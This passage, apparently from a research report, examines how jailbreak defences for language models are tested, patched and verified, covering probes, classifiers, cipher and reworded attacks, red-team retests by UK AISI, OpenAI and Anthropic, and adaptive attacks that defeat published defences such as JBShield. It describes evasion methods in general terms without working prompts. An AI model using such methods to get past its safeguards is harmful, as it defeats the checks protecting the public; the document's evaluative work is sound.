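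The probe adds almost no computation because it uses numbers the model has already produced. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

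On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe alone held the attack success rate to about 1.4%, almost as good as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes, as defence in depth requires, and their mistakes differed more than those of two separate classifiers. Combining them therefore worked better than using either alone.

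Anthropic says an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. That is plausible for encodings, but these results don't directly test it. The recorded attempts used a mixture of techniques, and the people who wrote them were not trying to fool a probe. The probe was also trained on the same kind of data as the classifiers. It may work on an unfamiliar code if the model represents the decoded request much as it would a plain one. A direct test would leave whole families of encodings out of training and measure how many of them the probe catches.

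In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of their scores to decide whether to block the conversation. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and none of their attacks got the system to answer all eight questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model.

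Of the defences described here, this one comes closest to holding against adaptive attackers while remaining practical for a company to deploy. But experts had already broken the two-stage version, and UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking later produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It is therefore reasonable to say that no defence has kept out every attacker. Adapting an attack is still not easy, since paid attackers with a description of the safeguards often needed dozens of hours.

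### Strong disguises and repeated attempts

An attacker can use a better disguise or try again with different wording. Most tests mix the two. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated them in an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, either in plain text or disguised as code to complete. In some tests they repeated the same prompt, and in others they reworded the request each time.

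They compared two defences. SAGE tells the model to assess the request before answering it, within the same response. LlamaGuard-3 is a separate classifier that checks the prompt first. The table shows how many of 100 requests got at least one harmful answer.

| Prompt | No defence | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, repeated | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Plain, reworded | 69 | not tested | 52 |
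| Code, repeated | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Code, reworded | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Disguising requests as code instead of writing them in plain text raised the number that got past SAGE from 7 to 67. Rewording them as well added only seven more, which could be chance. LlamaGuard-3 was more vulnerable to rewording, which raised the number of disguised requests that got past it from 13 to 57. Once the requests were reworded, the disguise made little difference (57 got through with it and 52 without).

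LlamaGuard-3 gives the same verdict each time an attacker repeats a prompt, so the attacker has to reword the prompt to get another chance of getting past it. SAGE has no separate verdict. Instead, the model writes a new assessment with every answer, and because that writing is partly random, an attacker can repeat the same prompt until the assessment comes out wrong. When the researchers removed the randomness in another round of tests, the number of requests that got past SAGE fell from 59 to 16, compared with a fall from 96 to 83 without any defence. They recommend using a separate check that gives a fixed verdict.

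Their results also show that an average over single attempts can mislead. On another small model, Gemma 2 9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and LlamaGuard-3 stopped 95.6%. But with 100 attempts per request, attackers succeeded on 12 requests against SAGE and 10 against LlamaGuard-3.

Under SAGE, the repeated code prompt succeeded on 67 requests, but only 24 of those got answers with specific, usable details. The experiment shows that a classifier can reliably block an encoded prompt and still let the request through when someone rewords it. It doesn't show that classifiers can generally cope with encodings, because the words of the request were still legible inside the code. A cipher that hides the words might be much harder for LlamaGuard-3 to block.

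### As models get better at codes

*Endless Jailbreaks With Bijection Learning* (2024) describes an attack that teaches a model a made-up code, and shows that more capable models can follow more complex encodings. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a researcher at the security company Adversa got encrypted instructions past Grok's and Gemini's safeguards, which apparently checked the text without decrypting it.

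Safeguards can improve too. Goldstein and colleagues argue that developers can protect models by scaling safeguards with the models' capabilities, and Sharma and colleagues' results with larger classifiers support this. Anthropic has also moved its classifiers to newer models as they became available. But cost gives companies a strong reason to keep classifiers smaller than the models they guard. Probes may ease this problem because they use the guarded model's own abilities.

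Encodings also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The second attack would therefore give an attacker answers only slightly better than guesses, even though the safeguards had failed. But the gap between 49% and 32% suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, and a model will probably make fewer mistakes with a code that is easier for it to follow.

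## Whether blocking a reported attack shows that the fix works

Since no defence has kept out every attacker, developers have to keep repairing their safeguards after release. It is easy to show that a repair blocks the reported attack by entering the old prompt into the new system and getting a refusal. But the developer had that prompt while making the repair, so a refusal is the least anyone should expect. Whether the repair blocks anything beyond that prompt depends on how the developer made it and how thoroughly it was tested.

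### From report to retest

The developer's staff first try to get the same harmful answers from the twenty prompts written in the one-letter shift. This can fail even when the report is accurate. If the attack works only one time in ten, there is about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five attempts will all fail, and the staff may wrongly close the report. They would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work. They may also be testing the wrong product, since a company's app and its programming interface can have different safeguards.

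Even expert testers can misjudge whether attackers can use a flaw. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use them, but it then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

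The staff also need to know which safeguard failed. In 2025 UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports about its biology safeguards. Some led OpenAI to change the product's code, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to train its classifiers further. The flaws included configuration errors that let text in or out without moderation. Retraining a classifier would not have fixed these errors, because the text never reached it.

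Twenty prompts in a single code are too few to retrain a classifier well, so the staff need variants of them. They can search their logs for similar conversations, ask red-teamers to write some, or have a language model write them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) calls the last method jailbreak proliferation. A language model is given one successful jailbreak and a different harmful request, and asked to write a jailbreak in the same style for the new request.

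Some of the variants don't work as attacks. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the language model was supposed to encode a request for help breaking into a network, but its text decodes to a vague question about secure access. If many variants are like this, the classifier may learn to block everything written in that code, harmless or not. The staff can filter out these variants by decoding each one and checking that it still gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model.

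The staff should also keep some variants out of training, and which ones they choose determines what the retest can show. If they set aside a random tenth of the one-letter-shift prompts, the classifier will have trained on plenty of others just like them. If they set aside all the two-letter shifts, the retest measures whether the fix carries over to a code that was not in the training data. They should also test each attack in more than one setting. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found that the best version of one encoding attack worked on 17% of requests to a small open-weight model, while 43% of requests succeeded with at least one of the 36 versions they tried.

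The developer then changes the safeguards. Anthropic says in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that an attack exposing a more basic weakness could take weeks or months to fix. Time pressure makes developers more likely to choose a narrow repair. Retraining can also reopen an old gap while closing a new one, which is the main reason to rerun jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

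#### Running the attack again

When the staff rerun the original prompts and the variants, an attack may fail for reasons other than the fix. For example, the company may have updated the model that week, and the new model may be worse at decoding the prompts. The staff can check for this by running the same prompts with the old safeguards on the same day. If the prompts also fail with the old safeguards, something other than the fix stopped them.

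Counting refusals can also give the wrong impression when an attack involves many steps. For GPT-5.6, its summer 2026 model family, OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated searches on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The model can make hundreds of tool calls on a task, and the attack counts as a success only if the whole task gets done. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives these results:

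| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, before the fix | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, after the fix | 0% |

The second row shows that the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability, so the attack in the last row failed because the safeguards stopped it, not because the jailbreak had weakened the model. This is unusually good evidence for a prompt claim, but the zero applies only to that jailbreak. To find out how much harder the fix made the attacker's job, OpenAI would have to repeat the search on the repaired safeguards and compare the computing needed to find the next jailbreak with the computing needed to find this one.

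#### Harmless traffic and release

Before release, the developer compares how often the old and new safeguards block harmless requests. A random sample of traffic can miss an increase in blocking that affects only a small group of users. If one conversation in 50,000 is about plant viruses, a sample of 100,000 contains about two of them, so the fix could block every plant virologist without noticeably changing the overall block rate. Developers therefore also need to test sets of difficult harmless requests. When Anthropic retrained a classifier in a trial repair, false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought adding more harmless advanced biology to the training data could reduce these false positives.

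Releasing a fix also takes time. In the same trial, Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to make a new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, but said that deploying it could take days. The attack keeps working until then. Someone also has to install the classifier on every product with the settings that the staff tested. This is routine, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.5 shows that it can go wrong.

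### How far patches carry over

Peng and colleagues tested how much a developer can learn from a single example of a jailbreak. They used six kinds of jailbreak to attack three models, including GPT-4o, while a separate classifier checked the inputs. The defender got one successful example of each kind. A language model then tried up to 1,000 times to write variants of each example, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the resulting variants and harmless conversations.

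The first test of the new classifier used the same techniques on new harmful requests. The second used altered techniques, to imitate attackers who change their methods after a fix. For the cipher attack, the training examples used a letter shift or numerical character codes, and the altered version used Morse code.

Anthropic later ran a similar trial on about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming exercise that Sharma and colleagues organised. It sorted the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half, trained a classifier on the variants, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

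| Trial | Attacks in the retest | Reduction in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Same techniques, new requests | more than 240-fold |
| Peng and colleagues | Altered techniques | more than 15-fold |
| Anthropic | Later attacks from the same exercise | about 20-fold |

Patches also work against altered versions of known attacks, but less well. In Peng and colleagues' trial, roughly four of every 1,000 previously successful attacks still worked if they used a known technique, compared with 64 of every 1,000 if they used an altered one. A developer who retested only with the known techniques would have underestimated the share of altered attacks that still worked by a factor of about sixteen.

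The same trial shows that two fixes can look similar when retested on known attacks but differ a good deal on altered ones. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns, matching the reported jailbreaks and their variants, for a filter to search for. After one example of each known technique, this cut the techniques' success rate more than 15-fold. But the patterns lost much more of their effect on altered techniques than the retrained classifier did. That makes sense for encodings, since a pattern that matches text in one code need not match the same text in another.

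When the researchers trained the classifier only on the reported examples, repeated many times, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across the two tests. Training on the full set of generated variants reduced that to about 1.3%. Retraining didn't noticeably increase refusals of ordinary requests, partly because the researchers set the new classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

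These results are encouraging for anyone who has to fix a jailbreak quickly, but they are weaker evidence about encodings. The 15-fold figure is an average over six kinds of attack, and only one of them is the cipher. Morse code is a published standard that may have been in a classifier's original training data. A code that a user invents in the conversation is probably harder to block.

Nobody attacked the retrained classifiers either. Peng and colleagues wrote the altered techniques in advance, and the people who wrote the later half of Anthropic's prompts were attacking the old classifier. Sorting the prompts by date was a good choice, because a real developer also has only past attacks to learn from. But many of the same people probably kept using techniques from the first half, presumably to ask the same few chemical-weapons questions. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who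 know how a developer makes fixes might design attacks to evade them.

Some later evidence comes from GPT-6 Astra, although it concerns general training and not the repair of one reported jailbreak. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed cyber tests were written by an attacker kept out of Astra's training. Even if all of Astra's failures were in that half, it refused 83% of that attacker's prompts, well above its predecessor's refusal rate on the whole set. The same calculation for high-risk biology gives at least 94.6%. The training therefore carried over to a new attacker, but the tests didn't include an attacker that was adapting to Astra.

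#### Fixing quickly instead of broadly

A narrow patch can still be useful if the next one comes soon enough. In 2025, Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It reasoned that such jailbreaks would be hard to find, that it would learn of them through paid bug reports and monitoring of public forums, and that it could usually fix them fast. A jailbreak that stops working after a day is of limited use to someone who needs help over weeks or months.

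This argument can hold even if individual fixes don't cover a whole class of attacks, but the developer has to learn of the jailbreak, which may not happen if attackers keep it to themselves or monitoring can't read the encoded text. Peng and colleagues add that quick repair may not be enough where a single answer can do great harm. The argument also fails if attackers can produce a working variant faster than the developer can release a patch. In an encoding attack, changing the encoding might take a few minutes, while Anthropic's trial repair took at least an hour and a half before release.

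### The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 tests

In April 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before release, and its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including in tasks where the model works through many steps by itself. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that UK AISI described the jailbreak in much the same way.

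OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards. UK AISI would normally have attacked the new version, but "a configuration issue in the version provided" kept it from verifying that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI doesn't explain the issue. Testing a wrongly configured system provides little evidence about the product. The test version could have a safeguard switched off or stricter settings, so an attack might succeed on one version and fail on the other.

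The same system card says that the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from OpenAI's other external red-teaming campaigns. This doesn't resolve the problem with UK AISI's test, because it describes different campaigns and covers only specific jailbreaks that the company already had. The public knows only that OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to the six-hour jailbreak and that UK AISI, which found it, could not confirm whether the changes worked. The fix may have worked. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the lack of confirmation, since it could have written only that it had updated its safeguards.

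UK AISI was able to retest GPT-5.6, released in July, more than once. Each time it reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system and UK AISI attacked again, and it found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI says UK AISI often developed them within hours, and that they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact on public benchmarks. Some worked on long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. UK AISI found these jailbreaks even though, by OpenAI's account, the safeguards on the largest GPT-5.6 model blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models.

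According to the system card, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks reported by UK AISI" by launch, and the institute "expects further red teaming to surface similar jailbreaks". OpenAI may well have blocked each reported jailbreak, but no fix was broad enough to stop the same team from finding another universal jailbreak in the following round. If OpenAI had claimed that any of these fixes secured the system against universal cyber jailbreaks, the next round would have proved the claim false.

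The fixes may still have made jailbreaks harder to find. If the first took the testers two hours and the last took twenty, for example, the fixes would have made finding one take ten times as long. OpenAI doesn't give times for the separate rounds. The system card also leaves out the techniques, for good reason, so outsiders can't tell whether the later jailbreaks were variants of earlier ones or whether any used encodings, though the word "similar" suggests that at least some were related.

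An earlier series of tests, from May to August 2025, went better. The same two teams met about once a week to work on OpenAI's biology safeguards. OpenAI says that towards the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find universal attacks, and set off so many moderation flags that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account. UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The testers still found jailbreaks, but in this case OpenAI described how the work had become harder.

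Cyber may be harder to fix. On deliberately hard test sets, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. The two sets contain different examples, so the gap is only a rough guide, though one would expect a gap in a field with so many honest users.

### Replaying a catalogue of old attacks

Some testers keep every jailbreak that has ever worked and try them all on each new model. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a tool for scanning AI systems, did this with three Claude models. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of 0DIN's catalogued jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

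The fall from 130 to 11 probably reflects real improvement, since Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on Fable. But the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The suspension in June cut 0DIN's testing short, and Hall calls 11 a minimum. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, the kinds of harmful request involved or the number of attempts per jailbreak. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in showing that old jailbreaks still work and that catalogues like its own are worth paying for. Hall's post is also not a very careful source, since it blames the suspension on a jailbreak that a well-known hacker had posted online, whereas most accounts trace the suspension to Amazon's report.

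The method would have a problem even with a better source, because a catalogue contains attacks that worked on older models. Suppose there are 1,000 techniques, and each of two models is vulnerable to a different random 100 of them. Testers find 50 that work on the older model and put them in a catalogue. When they try these on the newer model, only about five will work. The newer model will look ten times as robust, although both models are vulnerable to 100 techniques.

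Now suppose the developer obtains the catalogue and trains the newer model to refuse all 50 techniques. The count drops to zero, but about 95 techniques outside the catalogue still work. The replay then measures little more than whether the developer's training covered the list. Real techniques are related, so training on 50 would usually block some of the others too, but the replay can't show how many.

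Anthropic's own figures from 2025 illustrate why blocking more old attacks does not prove that a system is harder to break. The company collected successful attacks on an early version of its classifiers and ran them against two later systems. One, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, blocked 93.1% of the attacks. The other, which Anthropic was about to release, blocked 98.3%. Yet Anthropic warned that the released system might be less robust than the earlier red-teaming suggested, partly because it used smaller classifiers.

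Replaying old jailbreaks is still worthwhile because a successful replay reliably shows that the model is vulnerable. If an old jailbreak works on a new model, anyone who has saved a copy can use it without any skill, and the developer has missed something it could have tested for. If every old jailbreak fails, the developer has ruled out the easiest attacks but still needs to look for new ones. OpenAI does both for Astra, combining regression tests with a new round of attacks by its latest red-teaming models.

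### What an outside tester needs

An outside tester can verify a fix only on the exact version that the developer will release. For a chatbot, that means the same model, classifiers and thresholds, the same written policies, and the same connections between them. When GPT-5.5 was tested, one of these was wrong, so the fix could not be verified. The private red-teamers who tested GPT-5.6 used a custom connection built to mirror the product, which is convenient but may not have matched it accurately. A developer could give testers a record of every setting and let them repeat a few attacks on the public product after launch. Such checks should continue, because safeguards can also fail later. Anthropic says it would consider an output classifier outage that let harmful answers through somewhat worse than a universal jailbreak in circulation.

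Testers need enough time with the final version. Four private organisations attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on June 3, and OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. But OpenAI was changing the safeguards throughout, so the testers spent only part of that time on the version it released. Only the time after the last change counts as testing the fix. UK AISI needed six hours to break GPT-5.5, so an afternoon's retest would have been too short to show that the repaired version was any better.

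When attackers are already using a jailbreak, waiting a month for a full test would be foolish. The developer can release the patch at once and describe it as unverified until testers have finished.

Testers also need access to the safeguards' inner workings. If they see only a refusal, they can't tell whether the classifier recognised a hidden request or reacted to something superficial, such as a long string of odd characters. If it only reacted to the string, the next attacker just has to make the string look more ordinary. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let UK AISI read its monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A developer who also wants to know how long an outsider would need to get past the safeguards could have a second team test with only the access ordinary customers have.

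Finally, testers must be free to change the attack. Rerunning the twenty one-letter-shift prompts can confirm only a prompt claim. Testers should also be able to try a two-letter shift, then an arbitrary substitution, then a code that isn't based on letters, and report where the fix stops working. The public would then know how large a class of attacks the fix covers, which a single success rate can't show. Testers should also choose the harmful requests. OpenAI provided the queries for the GPT-5.5 test, which makes results easier to compare but lets a developer prepare its safeguards for those questions, even unintentionally.

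## What a failed search for jailbreaks can show

Suppose outside testers get the final version of a repaired system, enough time, and complete freedom to change the attack, and they still find no jailbreak. The developer will want to cite this as evidence that the fix works. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of attempts the testers made, but much more on the kinds of attempts.

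### What zero successes rule out

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

`(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. If a developer reruns twenty reported prompts once each and all of them fail, prompts of that kind could still succeed up to 14% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failed attempts, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million.

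Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final classifier system. The formula therefore gives an upper limit of about 15 successes per million attempts of the same kind, though the true rate could be far lower, or zero. If the one high-risk vulnerability that the testers did find counts as a success, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 24 per million.

The chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k independent tries is

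`1 − (1 − p)^k`

If a filter misses 1% of tries, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 100 tries and a 99% chance in 460. At the ceiling on the miss rate for Anthropic's system, an attacker would need about 46,000 tries for an even chance.

One success may not be enough for every attacker, however. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, which counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. If an attack works half the time, ten tries have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one success, but only a 0.1% chance of all succeeding. The first figure suits an expert who can recognise a good answer, while the second is closer to the position of a novice who can't.

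### Why the arithmetic can mislead

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. Given the hours of work that Cunningham and colleagues report, the testers averaged about one attempt every 32 seconds. That is too fast to invent a new attack each time, so most attempts were probably small variations on earlier ones. Suppose the testers tried 200 ideas about 1,000 times each, and all the variations on an idea failed for the same reason. They would then have made only 200 independent attempts, and the ceiling would be 1.5% of ideas instead of 0.0015% of attempts.

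The number of attempts also overstates how many candidate universal jailbreaks were tested. A universal jailbreak in this exercise had to get the model to answer eight questions, which would normally take at least eight attempts. The testers could therefore have fully tested at most about 25,000 candidates, even if none were repeats.

The retry formula has a different weakness, because success rates vary between requests. A filter that misses 1% of tries on average might miss each request 1% of the time, in which case 100 tries per request would get about 63% of requests through. Or it might always miss one request in 100 and always catch the rest, in which case 100 tries would get only the always-missed requests through. Testers can't distinguish these filters by trying each request once.

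The upper limit on the success rate applies only to attempts to find a jailbreak. Even if only 15 in a million of those attempts succeed, people who copy a working prompt may succeed almost every time.

The result of a failed search applies only to attempts like the testers' own. Medical researchers have a similar difficulty with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) notes that studies which look carefully for side effects report more of them, and advises reviewers to ask how rigorously each study looked. That question is also worth asking about searches for jailbreaks. UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking a month after Anthropic published its January result. Later, according to CNAS, UK AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. Fable 5 was a different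 model with different safeguards, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. But attempts made with older methods can't establish an upper limit on how often a new method will work.

Testers usually use an automatic grader to decide which attempts succeeded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sent a model the same harmful requests repeatedly. The measured success rate across these requests was 100% when the grader only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal check by hand.

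When a search finds no jailbreaks, the main worry is that the grader missed some. If it recognises only half of them, the ceiling on the success rate doubles, to about 3 in 100,000 for the Anthropic exercise. A grader can also mark harmless answers as harmful. If it did so once in every 10,000 harmless answers, it would produce about 20 false alarms in 198,000 attempts, and someone would have to check each one without dismissing a real jailbreak.

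### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the result of a search for jailbreaks depends on the kind of attack used. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

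The defences were of four kinds. Some add protective instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some put a filter around the model, and some rely on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. The attacks were also of four kinds:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to work out which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the results of its earlier attempts.
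- Search has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts so far.
- Human red-teaming relied on more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

All four methods use feedback from one attempt to improve the next, which a fixed list of old jailbreaks cannot do.

Nasr and colleagues tested two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. A reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of the harmful requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The other ten defend against prompt injection (planted instructions), so their failure rates are not jailbreak rates, but testing them poses the same problem.

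The table gives results for several of these defences on simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the tasks. The adaptive attack is the search method, which can use up to 800 queries per task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
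| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time even with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have got a perfect score on this test. When the adaptive search succeeded on the same model, it typically needed between 45 and 110 queries, which is not many.

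Some of the defences helped. Spotlighting and PIGuard each cut the adaptive attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to about 50%. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

The search included Base64, look-up tables, several other encodings and many other disguises. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among them. Familiar ideas worked once the attacker could adjust them to the defence.

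People did better than the search. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best individual's success rate was 75%. Most submissions failed, so the average success rate alone would have made MELON look nearly unbreakable. No more than 2.4% of submissions against it succeeded on any model, yet participants produced 69 successful attacks.

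These results are strong evidence against relying on a near-zero score from a fixed list of attacks. They don't show that the safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT would fail 90% of the time, because most of the filters were small and the automated attacker could see how confident each filter was, which a company would not normally show its customers. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. Someone who measures robustness by the attacker's effort would want to know both. Nasr and colleagues conclude that, even after a serious effort to break a defence, a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

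Researchers in image recognition had earlier discovered that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. They published many defences, which others broke with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017 Carlini and David Wagner got past ten detection methods in a single paper. Training on a fixed set of altered pictures didn't protect against new alterations. Generating new attacks on the classifier throughout its training worked better, although this protected it only against the type of alteration used. Language models are harder to test. Algorithms that need little computing power find attacks on image classifiers better than people do, but in 2025 people were still better than algorithms at attacking language models. Automated attacks have improved since, but an automated search that finds nothing is still weaker evidence of security for a chatbot than for an image classifier.

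#### JBShield

JBShield looks for two signals in a model's internal activity, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak, and blocks a request only if both are strong enough. The JBShield paper reports that an attack aimed at this defence had a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, could not repeat the designers' attack because the designers had not described it in detail or published its code. Derya and Sunar instead built their own, using an automated search that adds a string of text to a harmful request, and tried three versions on 100 requests.

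| What the search tried to weaken | Attacks it produced | Share that succeeded | Requests broken out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tendency to refuse | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| JBShield's signal for harmful content | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

If Derya and Sunar had stopped after the first version, they could have reported that JBShield stood up well to an attack designed to suppress refusals. The second version succeeded far more often because it weakened one of the two signals that JBShield needs. In the final version, the jailbreak signal was still present in every attack, but JBShield ignored it because the other signal was too weak.

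The combined attack is the strongest by Derya and Sunar's measure, which counts successes as a share of the attacks that the search managed to produce. As a share of all 100 requests, it did no better than the second version. Across five settings, the combined attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. It kept working when Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, so the weakness seems to lie in the rule that both signals must be present. Against another version of JBShield, which adjusts the model's internal activity instead of blocking the request, the attack succeeded at most 30.7% of the time.

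Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement for JBShield, which compares the model's activity at several points with its activity on ordinary requests and flags anything unusual. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. This is much better evidence than a 0% success rate on a fixed list of attacks, because the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. But like JBShield's designers, they tested their own defence, and another team might find an attack they missed.

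All these attacks required full access to the model and the defence, which an outsider doesn't have with a commercial chatbot. They also left the harmful request readable, so they are not evidence about encoding attacks.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

Testers can learn more from a prompt by measuring how often it works than by trying it once, because a model may refuse a request 999 times and answer it on the next try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent small open-weight models 313 harmful questions without a jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer to each question, 1.6% of the questions got harmful answers. When it answered each question 10,000 times, 74% got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

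Failures this rare matter because companies' models answer so many queries. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give about one harmful answer a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

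Sampling every prompt 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They make an altered version of the model that is more willing to give harmful answers, collect answers from it, and correct for the alteration:

`estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)`

Here k is the number of answers, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models give that answer. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each of them. The estimate for the original is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. A tester sampling the original directly would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one harmful answer. In tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.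 It requires access to the model's internal settings, so a developer could use it but most outside testers could not.

#### From a hundred tries to a thousand

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to use the results of an attacker's first 100 attempts to predict how many requests the attacker would break in 1,000 attempts. They used 159 harmful requests, three automated attacks and two models.

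The obvious method, applying the retry formula to each request with its success rate from the first 100 tries, gives predictions that are too low. A request that failed all 100 times gets an estimated rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. The method's predictions were 12 percentage points too low on average, and none were too high. In one case, it predicted that an attack on GPT-4.1 mini would break 77% of requests, and the attack broke 93%.

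Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success rates of different requests follow a smooth curve, so that some requests with no successes yet have low rates rather than rates of zero. Their preferred formula is

`broken after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − broken after n tries) × (n/N)^α`

where α depends on how the success rates are spread. Suppose 60% of requests are broken after 100 tries and α is 0.3. The formula then predicts 80% after 1,000 tries and 90% after 10,000, so each tenfold increase in tries halves the number of requests still unbroken. The average error with this formula was 1.7 points.

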